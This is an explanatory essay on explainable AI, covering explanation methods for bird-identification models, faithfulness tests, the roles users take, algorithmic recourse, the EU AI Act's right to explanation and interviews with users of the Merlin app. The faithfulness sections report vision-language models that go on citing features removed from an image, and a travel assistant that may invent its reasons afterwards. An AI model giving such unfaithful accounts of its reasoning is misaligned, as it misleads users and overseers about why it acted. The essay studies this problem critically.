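# What explanations let people do with AI systems, and how explainability research has framed the user's role

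## What an AI explanation is, and the main forms it takes

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on methods that explain an AI system's outputs or behaviour to people. It is needed because of how developers now build most AI systems. In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules and can later check which of them ran. In machine learning, the developer supplies examples, and a training procedure infers the rules from them. In *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, a doctoral thesis on explanations for people without technical training, Chromik (2021) traces the "black box" problem to this step: an observer can see the model's inputs and outputs but can't make sense of the operations between them. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, those operations are sums and products involving millions of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with access to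 the file can print out the weights, but they have no labels such as "wing" or "beak" to show what they represent.

A model can be right for bad reasons, and accuracy figures do not reveal this. Chromik recounts an experiment in which a model scored well at telling dogs from wolves in photographs, but an explanation method showed that it was relying on whether there was snow in the background. An XAI method adds something to the model's output, such as a marked-up picture or a list of features, that gives a person some idea of what produced it.

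### One photograph, five explanations

Researchers often test these methods on bird identification, which is also a convenient example here. Merlin, a phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, names the birds in users' photos and sound recordings. In *Help Me Help the AI*, an interview study with Merlin users, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) uploaded a photo of a Marsh Wren, and the app identified it as a House Wren. Experienced birders make the same mistake, as both birds are small and brown. According to the *Marsh Wren Similar Species Comparison* in All About Birds, the Cornell Lab's guide, the Marsh Wren has a pale eyebrow and black-and-white streaks down its back and lives among reeds, while the House Wren lacks the dark streaking and tends to live near people.

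Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's model, so they drew mock-up explanations in four forms that other bird-recognition models can produce (heatmap, example, concept and prototype). The mock-ups show what a user would see, but not how Merlin works.

A heatmap explanation lays colour over the user's own photo. Red marks the regions that counted as evidence for House Wren, perhaps the head and most of the back. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most popular ways of making such a map from a network that somebody has already trained. Late in its processing, an image network of the kind they studied holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and records where in the picture the pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first works out how strongly the score for a class, say House Wren, would respond to a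 small change in each cell of each grid. It averages those responses to get one weight per grid, adds the grids together in proportion to their weights, and sets negative totals to zero. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, feature maps $A^k$ and $Z$ cells per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

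The heatmap $L^c$ is coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so a wren's whole eyebrow might fit inside one cell. A more serious limit is that a heatmap shows where the evidence lay but not what the network did with it, so the maps for House Wren and Marsh Wren could both cover the same head and back. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of one dog photo, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

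An example-based explanation shows the user a few House Wren photos from the training data, either those the model treats as most similar to the new picture or those that most influenced the output towards House Wren. The user compares them with the new picture by eye, but the explanation doesn't show whether the similarity is in the plumage, the pose or the light.

A concept explanation gives the user a list of named concepts, each with a score. For the wren, it might list "brown back" and "short tail" with positive scores for House Wren, and "white eyebrow" with a negative score too small to change the answer. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that first predicts 112 attributes of the bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts one of 200 species from those attributes alone. If the model misses the wren's eyebrow, the user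 can therefore mark it as present, and the model recomputes the species.

Prototype explanations pair parts of the photo with parts of known cases. For example, one might show a box around the wren's tail next to a tail cut from a House Wren photo in the training data. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a network with ten prototypes for each species, each corresponding to a patch of a real training photo. The network compares every patch of a new photo with every prototype, converts the closest match for each prototype to a similarity score, and ranks the species by weighted sums of these scores. In the paper's example, a photo of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

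A counterfactual explanation, which Kim and colleagues did not mock up, states what would have to differ in the input for the output to change. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) take two photos that the model labels differently and look for the fewest regions to copy from one into the other to change the label. Their search tries every swap of a single region (strictly, of the network's features for that region), keeps the one that most raises the target species' score, and repeats. In one example, swapping the beak changed the label from Crested Auklet to Red-faced Cormorant. For the wren, the explanation might be that with the head from this other photo, the output would have been Marsh Wren. The user learns which part distinguishes the two species in this model, which she could not learn from a heatmap for House Wren alone.

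Explanations of language systems also take other forms. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), studies highlighted passages of the input, written reasons, and the step-by-step reasoning a model produces before its answer.

### Local and global explanations

All five forms can serve as local explanations, which explain a single output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, for instance that it separates the two wrens mainly by the pattern on the back and makes mistakes when the back is out of view. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) note that concept explanations are usually global, since a concept that matters for a species may not show in every photo of it. To make local versions for their bird study, they crossed out the concepts absent from the picture.

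Users generalise about a system whether or not anyone gives them a global explanation. A mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves and when it fails. Chromik, summarising work in psychology and design, describes people as forming one for any system they use and adjusting it with every interaction. A birder who has seen Merlin misname two wrens may decide that the app is poor at identifying small brown birds. A local explanation of the second mistake then becomes part of her mental model, and she may apply that explanation well beyond the photo it was about.

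### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method, meaning it explains a model after training without changing it. The networks built by Koh and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are interpretable by design because they compute their predictions from attributes and prototype matches, respectively.

Rudin, a co-author of the prototype network, argues that only built-in explanations are acceptable for high-stakes decisions. Rudin describes a post-hoc explanation as a second, simpler model of the original. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. Since it does not, it is wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Even an explanation that reproduces the original's outputs can misdescribe how the original produced them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate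 with race in the data, so an explanation model could imitate the predictions quite accurately with a rule about race, which the original never used.

Koh and colleagues tested the usual objection to interpretable models, that they are less accurate, on two tasks. Their best concept model was slightly less accurate at identifying bird species, with an error rate of 19.9 percent against 17.5 percent for a standard network. At grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the concept models did as well as the standard one or slightly better.

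A more serious problem is that the labels in a built-in explanation may be misleading. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the predicted concepts back to the image and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful in it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related fault, leakage, in which the concept scores carry extra information about the image, which the final stage uses in place of the concepts. A score labelled "white eyebrow" might then contain traces of the background, and a user who corrects it would be changing something other than the eyebrow. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already warned that researchers should verify claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" with the same tests they apply to post-hoc methods. That seems right, because building the explanation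 into the model guarantees that the scores are used in the computation but not that their labels are accurate.

### Convincing and unfaithful

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and point out that a method can have either property without the other.

Suppose the Marsh Wren in the photo is sitting in front of a fence post, and the model labels it a House Wren because it learned to associate posts with House Wrens from its training photos. The explanation on the screen, however, lists a brown back and a short, cocked tail. Both are visible in the photo, and most birders would accept them as signs of a House Wren, but neither affected the output. The user misidentifies the bird and also misunderstands when the app fails.

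Users cannot detect this problem by studying the explanation more closely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change. Grad-CAM's maps did, but those of Guided Backpropagation, another popular method, stayed the same however many layers the team randomized. With two further methods, the shape of a bird remained visible long after the top layers had been randomized. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces contours without a trained model and could outline a wren's eyebrow and streaked back.

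Explanations in words can be checked more directly. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, for an answer and the reasons behind it. They then edited a feature that the reasons mentioned and asked again. One model had identified a racket by its strings. After the team replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings. The test allowed a model to keep its answer if the rest of the picture supported it, but not to cite the missing feature. On a scale where 1 means that both answer and reasons fitted every edited picture, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) scored highest. Some failures may come from misreading the edited picture, and Ding and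 colleagues note that a pass shows only that these particular edits revealed no inconsistency.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, requires a faithful heatmap to identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Testers commonly delete the highlighted regions and check how the output changes, but the result depends on the size of the deleted patches and what replaces them. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

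### The people, and what they do with the output

Chromik sorts the people around a system by their relation to it. Developers build the system and mostly want technical detail. End-users did not build it but use it for their own tasks, as a birder uses Merlin or a physician uses a diagnostic aid. Affected persons, such as loan applicants or defendants, are people whose cases others decide with the help of AI, and they may never use the system themselves. Some systems, including Merlin, have no affected persons. Chromik expects end-users to want both local and global explanations, and affected persons to want local ones so that they can challenge a decision or find out what they would need to change.

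Trust, an attitude towards a system, also differs from reliance, the act of following its advice. A birder may think poorly of Merlin and still write down its incorrect identification, "House Wren", because it is getting dark and she has no field guide. Another may admire the app but overrule it because she saw streaks on the bird's back. The first birder shows overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, and a questionnaire about her trust in the app would not have predicted it.

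An explanation can be judged by whether it is true of the model and by what a person can do with it. Sun treats faithfulness and utility, meaning help towards a user's goal, as separate measurements, with plausibility as a third. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an invented text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs that come with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions with the heatmap than without it, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model works. A complete printout of a network's weights, by contrast, leaves out nothing the model learned, but a birder couldn't use it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not take users' performance as evidence of faithfulness. Nor is a high faithfulness score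 evidence that an explanation will help a birder identify the next wren.

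## Theories of what explanations are for, and the role each gives the user

One user of a bird identification app may want the right name for a wren, another may want to learn to tell wrens apart without the app, and a third may want the app to stop confusing wren species. All three could ask for an explanation, but the same one is unlikely to serve them all. Since about 2016, a number of mostly theoretical papers have tried to say what explanations are for, and each implies something about what the user is supposed to do.

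### From the model to the person

Researchers coined the term "explainable AI" about half a century ago for expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, call current explainability research a second wave, set off by the popularity of machine learning.

Early papers in this wave often called a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, collected their reasons for wanting interpretability and found that these reasons differed and sometimes conflicted. They included trusting the model, finding causes in the world, knowing whether the model would work under new conditions, informing a human decision-maker, and checking that decisions were fair. Lipton argues that the usual accuracy scores don't capture these aims. For example, a model trained to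 predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched its training records, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when they can't write down everything they want from a system, a problem they call incompleteness. For example, people may be unable to list every way the system might fail or to define fairness so that it covers every kind of discrimination. They don't need explanations when mistakes do little harm or when long use has shown that the system works, as in the paper's example of sorting mail by postal code.

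They also proposed three levels of testing whether an explanation is good. Researchers can watch experts use it in their real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients. They can give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. Or they can leave people out and use a formal measure, such as how few features the model relies on. Only the tests with experts directly measure whether the explanation achieves its purpose, but they are the most expensive.

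In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) objected that most XAI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user, which Miller compared to inmates running an asylum. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew four findings from them. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two selected causes, not the complete set. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explaining is also social, so a good explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes.

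Miller illustrates the contrast with a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" need only mention the six legs, not the eyes or wings. An ordinary heatmap does poorly by this standard because it doesn't compare the label with an alternative, and it is the same for an expert and a beginner.

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) starts from the question "explainable to whom?" An engineer and a passenger in the same self-driving car, for example, may need different things explained. In the paper's case study, sixty people played Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and explained their moves aloud. The researchers collected over 2,000 pairs of moves and reasons and trained a network on them to produce similar explanations for an AI player's moves. One version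 of the network received only the small window around the frog that the AI player itself used, while another received the whole screen. Participants generally preferred detailed reasons, which they felt gave them a more stable idea of how the player behaved. But the whole-screen version, which was built to give more detail, could also mention things the AI player had never taken into account. Putting the user first can therefore make explanations less faithful, and Ehsan and Riedl accept some loss of faithfulness in exchange for reasons that are quick and easy to follow.

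Liao and Varshney turned the human-centred approach into a procedure. Liao and other colleagues had interviewed 20 designers about 16 AI applications and collected more than 50 questions that users ask, in nine groups. Some are about the output: why this, why not that, what would I have to change. Others are about how accurate the system is, what data it learned from, and what anyone can do with its output. A heatmap answers none of those. Designers should find out which questions their users have and only then choose a method, with the aim of "actionable understanding", meaning enough understanding for the user's purpose and no more. (Some researchers who study models for their own sake have since taken up actionability as a test too.)

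### Six roles for the user

Users have at least six roles in the literature, and one person may hold several. For example, Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when she starts using it, and the reasons for a particular score when she treats a patient. There are finer divisions, including a catalogue of 60 user actions, but these six roles differ in what would count as success.

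In Miller's survey, an explainer passes knowledge to an "explainee", whose role is roughly that of someone who receives a reason and only has to understand it. Researchers can test for success by asking people whether they understood and were satisfied. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, used this kind of test on a system that detects fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews, then had a language model write explanations in those terms. A further 166 people compared these with highlighted words and rated the written explanations higher on understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. These ratings don't show whether participants would catch more fake reviews. Greater persuasiveness may not be a benefit either, since an explanation that persuades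 people when the detector is wrong does harm.

The same preference for ratings and attitudes appears in the wider literature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) reviewed 58 studies with end-users and sorted the effects of explanations under trust, transparency, understandability, usability and fairness, with no separate heading for the accuracy of users' decisions. Miller had warned that the two parties to an explanation may want different things. The user may want to understand a decision, while whoever deploys the system wants her to trust it, and a convincing reason might win that trust better than the true one.

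As a judge of advice, the user decides whether to follow a system's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the rationale for this role, which is that if a system can explain itself, people can check whether its reasoning is sound. The user succeeds by following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a user who accepts everything has failed even if the system is usually correct.

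An explanation given to a learner is judged by how well she handles new cases later. Psychologists cited by Miller hold that learning is the main function of explanation in everyday life. Kawakami and colleagues proposed in 2022 that XAI should treat users as learners, and *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* (Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty, 2023) describes what this would involve. Designers would agree on learning objectives first and then assess whether users had met them. They would also ask users to produce explanations, drawing on the finding that people can learn more this way than by receiving them. For example, a bird app might ask the user why she thinks a bird is a House Wren before it shows her anything.

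Treating users as learners can leave little room for XAI as most researchers practise it. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty note that simple, satisfying explanations can make people feel they understand when they don't, and that explanations based on accidental patterns in the data can teach them something false. They suggest that for some purposes it may be enough to tell users about the model's limits or let them experiment with it, without explaining it. Designers who treat users as learners must also decide what users should learn. A birder using an identification app could learn about wrens or about when the app makes mistakes, and progress in one may not bring progress in the other.

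Liao and Varshney list correcting the system as a job for developers, who use explanations to debug and improve a model. End-users can do a limited version of this. In Koh and colleagues' bird network, for example, a user's correction applies only to the photo in front of her, and the network may well make the same mistake on the next one. A lasting correction requires changing the model, and success would then mean fewer errors on new cases. According to Lipton, human supervision remains worthwhile when the model makes mistakes on cases that people get right.

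Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 for people who have received a decision and want a different one. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes the proposal as a way to give meaningful explanations to people affected by algorithmic decisions. An explanation of this kind succeeds if the person gets a different outcome, either by overturning the decision or by meeting its requirements next time.

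A collaborator works with the system over several exchanges. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) argue that researchers still mostly study explanations as finished objects, although many people now use AI through conversation. They imagine a student, Kimi, who gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. She is misreading which term to isolate, and a human tutor would have noticed and tried something else. They therefore want researchers to evaluate the whole exchange, including how the person and the system recover from misunderstandings. A more demanding standard is human-AI synergy, which means that the person and the AI together outperform whichever does better alone.

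Conversation can also make it hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful. In another of their scenarios, a user asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it cites his earlier remarks about travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. He is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the assistant came up with the reason afterwards.

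### The argument from understanding to better decisions

Researchers who expect explanations to help a judge of advice usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. An explanation gives the user an understanding of how the model reached its output.
2. Understanding how the model reached its output lets the user tell good outputs from bad ones.
3. Therefore explanations improve the user's decisions.

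Explanations clearly help in some cases. Someone who learns that a model labeled an image "wolf" because of snow in the background has a good reason to ignore the label. But this works only if she reads the explanation, the explanation is accurate, and she knows that snow is not part of a wolf. Critics have questioned each of these conditions.

Rudin rejects the claim that explanations added to a black box after training give understanding, because they may misdescribe the model. Sarkar (2022) expects the problem to grow with model size, perhaps until explanation becomes impossible, but finds that prospect less worrying than it sounds because models can be useful even when the explanations are wrong. A psychological objection comes from an experiment by Eiband and colleagues, cited by Liao and Varshney, in which a food recommender's explanations with no useful content produced about as much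 trust as real ones. This suggests that a user's feeling that she understands the system is poor evidence that she does.

Liao and Varshney's main criticism is of the assumption that users who understand a model can tell its good outputs from its bad ones. A user may know how the model made its prediction and still be unable to say whether the reasoning is flawed, because she lacks the knowledge or attention to judge it. A beginner may learn that the app relied on a short, cocked tail without knowing whether that is good evidence for a House Wren. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help, and those who could see how the model weighed each feature were worse at noticing its mistakes. Liao and Varshney report that telling people how uncertain each prediction is has repeatedly done more than explaining the prediction to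 help them rely on the model appropriately. Others argue that explanations help only when they make an answer easy to check.

A different group of critics doubts that people need to understand the model. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical property amounts to it. People mostly want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and they can often pursue those ends in other ways. A bank worried about racial bias, for example, could compare its model's error rates across groups without explaining any individual decision. Krishnan argues that calling this a "black box problem" mistakes one possible solution for the problem and overlooks the others.

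*Trust in AI* (2022) similarly holds that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with the black box is both. Lipton had already observed that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, accuracy should be enough to earn it.

None of this strictly refutes the argument that explanations improve decisions, since other methods could improve them too. Krishnan is better read as asking anyone who recommends an explanation to show that it serves the purpose better than a direct test would. The best reply comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's idea of incompleteness. A direct test requires someone to know what to test for. Nobody had a reason to test the pneumonia model for the asthma pattern before someone noticed it, but inspecting what the model had learned could reveal it. Krishnan is therefore more persuasive when people can state their aim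 exactly than when they are looking for faults they haven't yet imagined.

### Whether people want an explanation

The argument also assumes that users will read the explanation and think about it. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) say in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that users often won't. They borrow a theory from Sharot and Sunstein, in which people decide whether to seek information by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding of something they care about. If the combined estimate is negative, people avoid the information, and if it is zero, they ignore it.

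These estimates are often wrong. Someone who believes the system is usually right sees no use in checking its reasons. Someone planning her finances may skip the part headed "limitations" because it would make her anxious. After a few weeks with an assistant, a user may wrongly think she knows how it works and stop reading its explanations. People can also want too much explanation. A user may keep asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad result because she believes understanding the forecast will let her prevent the result, even though it depends on events beyond her control.

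Beretta and Rinzivillo offer a way to interpret earlier findings, but they ran no experiment and don't show how common each pattern is. Their account makes the familiar remedy of clearer or more complete explanations look less promising, because these won't reach a user who skips explanations she expects to be useless or unpleasant. They are especially concerned about AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf. An agent that explains every step may overwhelm the user, and if she ignores its explanations, it has no effective supervision.

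Another remedy is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", for example by asking users to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance somewhat, but participants liked them least. Liao and Varshney add that some people find this effort harder than others. In one of Liao's studies, where people labelled examples for a model, explanations lowered the satisfaction of those who scored low on a measure of how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

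### Evidence about the user's own ideas

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes changing what AI decision tools do. Most recommend an answer and give reasons for it, and the user can accept or reject it. Even a perfectly clear explanation keeps the user's attention on that answer and gives little help with assessing others. According to research the paper draws on, people who decide well form a few likely hypotheses by intuition, then look for evidence for and against each. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it did best. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

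Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", leaves the hypotheses to the user. He sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from a photograph and some facts about the patient. Of seven possible diagnoses, it highlights the three likely ones without showing which it ranks first. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's place on the back, its colour, the scarring, the occasional bleeding) and against it (its asymmetric shape, the itching, a recent change of colour). She can then select melanoma and compare the two. A counterfactual explanation would give only the reasons the machine did not choose melanoma, while this tool would also list the evidence for it.

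The user here is closer to a collaborator than to a judge of advice, since she does the reasoning and the machine gives feedback on it. The machine still influences her, because the shortlist of three is itself a kind of advice. If the right diagnosis is missing from it, she has to think to look elsewhere.

Miller intends the approach for important decisions that people make rarely and with time to think, and accepts that plain recommendations may be better for decisions made in bulk. He asks why people who ignore explanations would pay attention to evidence, and answers that they would control what they see and could follow their natural way of deciding. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people to choose between a friend who gives them answers and one who comments on their ideas, only three chose the friend who gives answers. This is weak evidence about software, and Miller expects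 such tools to take more effort to use and to be less popular as a result.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later tested the proposal in *Towards the New XAI*. They built a version based on weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Participants who used it decided more accurately, and relied less on the AI, than those who received a recommendation or those who received only an explanation. However, they showed slightly more under-reliance (failing to use the AI's help when it is right) than the group that received recommendations. At least in these experiments, people used evidence about their own hypotheses.

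### Recourse for the affected person

Someone whom a bank has turned down for a loan has no advice to judge and no part in the decision. She may want to know what would get her accepted. Algorithmic recourse is the study of how to answer that, and Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, sets out the standard definition. Let $x$ be the data about a person and $h(x)$ the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For an applicant with $h(x)=0$, recourse is the cheapest feasible change that produces an approval:

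$$x^{*} = \underset{x' \in F(x)}{\arg\min}\ \mathrm{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x') = 1$$

Here $F(x)$ contains the situations the applicant could realistically reach. She can take a better-paid job but can't change her date of birth. Beretta gets the same effect by giving impossible changes an infinite cost.

Suppose a bank scores applicants by subtracting twice their debts from their income, both in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10 scores 20, so the bank refuses her. She could reach 30 either by earning 10 more (50 − 20 = 30) or by repaying 5 of the 10 she owes (40 − 10 = 30).

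Which one counts as recourse depends on the cost function. If every thousand earned or repaid takes the same effort and cost is the total effort, repaying 5 has the lowest cost. If cost is the straight-line distance between the old and new figures, the best option is to earn 2 more and repay 4, a distance of about 4.5. If cost is the number of items she has to change, earning 10 more and repaying 5 are equally good. If she has no savings and can't repay anything, her only option is to earn 10 more. The model is the same in every case, so the recommendations differ because the assumptions about the applicant's circumstances differ.

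Beretta criticises the usual assumptions. When distance is used to measure difficulty, a raise of $700 a month counts as equally hard for someone who earns $8,000 and someone who earns $1,200, and improving one's situation counts as exactly as hard as worsening it by the same amount. Distance also ignores the effects that one change has on another. If the applicant above puts half of any raise towards her debts, a raise of 5 is enough, because her income goes up to 45 and her debts fall to 7.5, which gives a score of 30. If income and debts were treated as independent, the calculated raise would be twice as large.

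Explaining a refusal is also different from recommending what to do about it. Beretta gives the example of a student who fails a multiple-choice exam. Telling her that she would have passed with answer A to question 3 and answer B to question 6 explains the failure, but it would help her little if she takes a new exam next week. Advice to study derivatives and integrals would be more useful.

Recourse changes the person's situation but leaves the model as it was. After the applicant repays her 5 thousand, the bank's formula still counts each thousand of debt twice, for her and for everyone who applies after her. If that weighting is unfair, her recourse does nothing to correct it. Recourse is also the wrong remedy if the bank made a mistake. Suppose her debts were really 5 and the bank had recorded 10. Her true score was 30, and she needs a way to contest the refusal. Lipton argues that an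 explanation is useful for this only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false and comes with a procedure for changing the decision when they are. "Your recorded debts are 10" meets the condition on claims, but "Your profile was insufficient" is too vague to be shown false.

### The right to explanation in the EU AI Act

European law gives some people affected by a decision the right to ask for an explanation of it. The EU's data protection regulation already required organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, as Liao and Varshney note. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, goes further for certain decisions that rest on the output of a "high-risk" system. High-risk uses include hiring, education and credit assessment; they also include critical infrastructure, but Article 86 exempts those systems. A person can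 demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must give the explanation, rather than the company that built the system. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

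Article 86 is binding law. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set the article to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, for uses such as lending until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not name Article 86, but it covered the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. If those rules were postponed, a loan applicant who invoked her right under Article 86 in the meantime might first have to argue about whether her bank's system counted as high-risk.

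Article 86 protects the user in the role of affected person. It gives nothing to a loan officer who wants to judge the system's advice or a trainee who wants to learn from the system. Even the applicant is entitled only to an explanation, not a new decision. The bank has to tell her what part the score played and what mattered most in the decision, but it doesn't have to work out her easiest route to approval or change its formula.

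## Interviews with users of a bird-identification app

Researchers have mostly cast users as learners, judges or collaborators without asking which role they would prefer. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 active users of Merlin, showed them explanations the app could one day offer, and asked for their opinions. In most laboratory experiments on AI advice, the experimenter decides in advance what an explanation is for, and participants look at it and then accept or reject the model's answer. An interview might reveal that a user would rather use the explanation to take a better photo, which these experiments cannot detect.

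Several earlier studies of what users want from explanations had presented clinicians with hypothetical or prototype systems. Merlin's users already had the app on their phones and could describe times it had worked well and times it had failed.

### Who took part and what they saw

Kim and colleagues advertised the study on Twitter, a birding Discord server and several Slack workspaces, including one for people who apply AI to conservation. They also wrote to Twitter accounts that had mentioned Merlin. From the replies they picked people who differed as much as possible in their knowledge of birds and of AI. Seven were beginners at birding, six had some years' practice or could name most local birds, and seven had long experience or worked with birds. Five used, studied or worked with AI in their daily lives, and two said they knew nothing about it. Two participants had not realised that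 Merlin used AI. All but one opened the app at least once a week.

The interviews took place over Zoom in July and August 2022 and lasted about an hour each. The team asked participants how they used the app, then asked what they wanted to know about it, and finally showed them the mock-up explanations. The mock-ups therefore could not have influenced what participants asked for in the first two parts.

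The mock-ups accompanied three real Merlin identifications. Merlin correctly identified an Evening Grosbeak, mistook the Marsh Wren for a House Wren, and wrongly answered Ruby-throated Hummingbird for the third, a mistake the researchers thought no person would make. Participants saw heatmap, example, concept and prototype explanations for these identifications in random order. They said what they liked and disliked about each form and whether they wanted it in the app. The researchers made clear that they had drawn the explanations themselves and had no connection with Merlin's developers.

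### Curiosity and effort

Participants filled in a survey based on the bank of user questions that Liao and colleagues had compiled. For every question, most or all participants either already had a good idea of the answer or were curious to learn it.

Participants' interest shrank when the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to learn how the app worked. Ten indicated that they wouldn't make much. Some would read documentation if it was easy to find, or listen to a podcast, but would not go looking. The main exceptions were three participants who developed AI systems in their own work. Two of them were ready to contact Merlin's developers, and one wanted to get the data and experiment with it. Three keen birders were also unusually curious, especially about hard cases such as mockingbirds, which imitate other species. One beginner preferred not to know how the app worked, so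 as not to "ruin the mystique".

Participants had more requests when they discussed their own use of Merlin than when they discussed the system itself. Eight wanted the app to show its confidence in an identification. A ninth suggested that it give a vaguer answer when its confidence was low, for example that the bird belonged to the wren family. Six wanted a general idea of what the app was good and bad at. Four wanted more detailed results. One of them found it hard to tell which sound Merlin had matched to which name when several birds sang at once, and wanted the app to mark the matching moment in the recording. Others wanted it to specify the type of sound, since one species may have several songs as well as alarm calls and juvenile calls.

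Kim and colleagues report that all participants wanted practically useful information, but that is a broad category. The particular wishes just listed came from 15 named participants, and no single wish came from more than eight. Several of the wishes are not for explanations in the usual XAI sense. A confidence score or a mark on a recording adds detail to the output without explaining how the model produced it. The wish for confidence scores fits the evidence that Liao and Varshney report in favour of showing uncertainty.

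### What users already did for the app

Many participants had worked out on their own how to get better results. The participant labelled P1 in the paper, who had some years of birding experience and a basic knowledge of AI, had the most elaborate routine. P1 had noticed that Merlin did best with a bird seen from the side in clear outline, and so chose photos taken from that angle, left out any that were blurred or had something in front of the bird, and sometimes raised the brightness or contrast before uploading. P9, an experienced birder, pointed the phone's microphone towards the bird and made sure the recording was long enough.

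Others tested the app to find out where it failed. Four had tried to fool it with non-bird sounds, including those of other animals and their own impressions of birdsong. Two had tested it more systematically by shortening a recording or removing the location from a query, then checking whether the answer changed.

These habits are the best evidence in the study that users want to help the app, because people made the effort unprompted. They also show how much users can learn about the app without an explanation. P1 built a fairly detailed mental model of what Merlin needed by trying things and looking at the results.

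### Four intended uses

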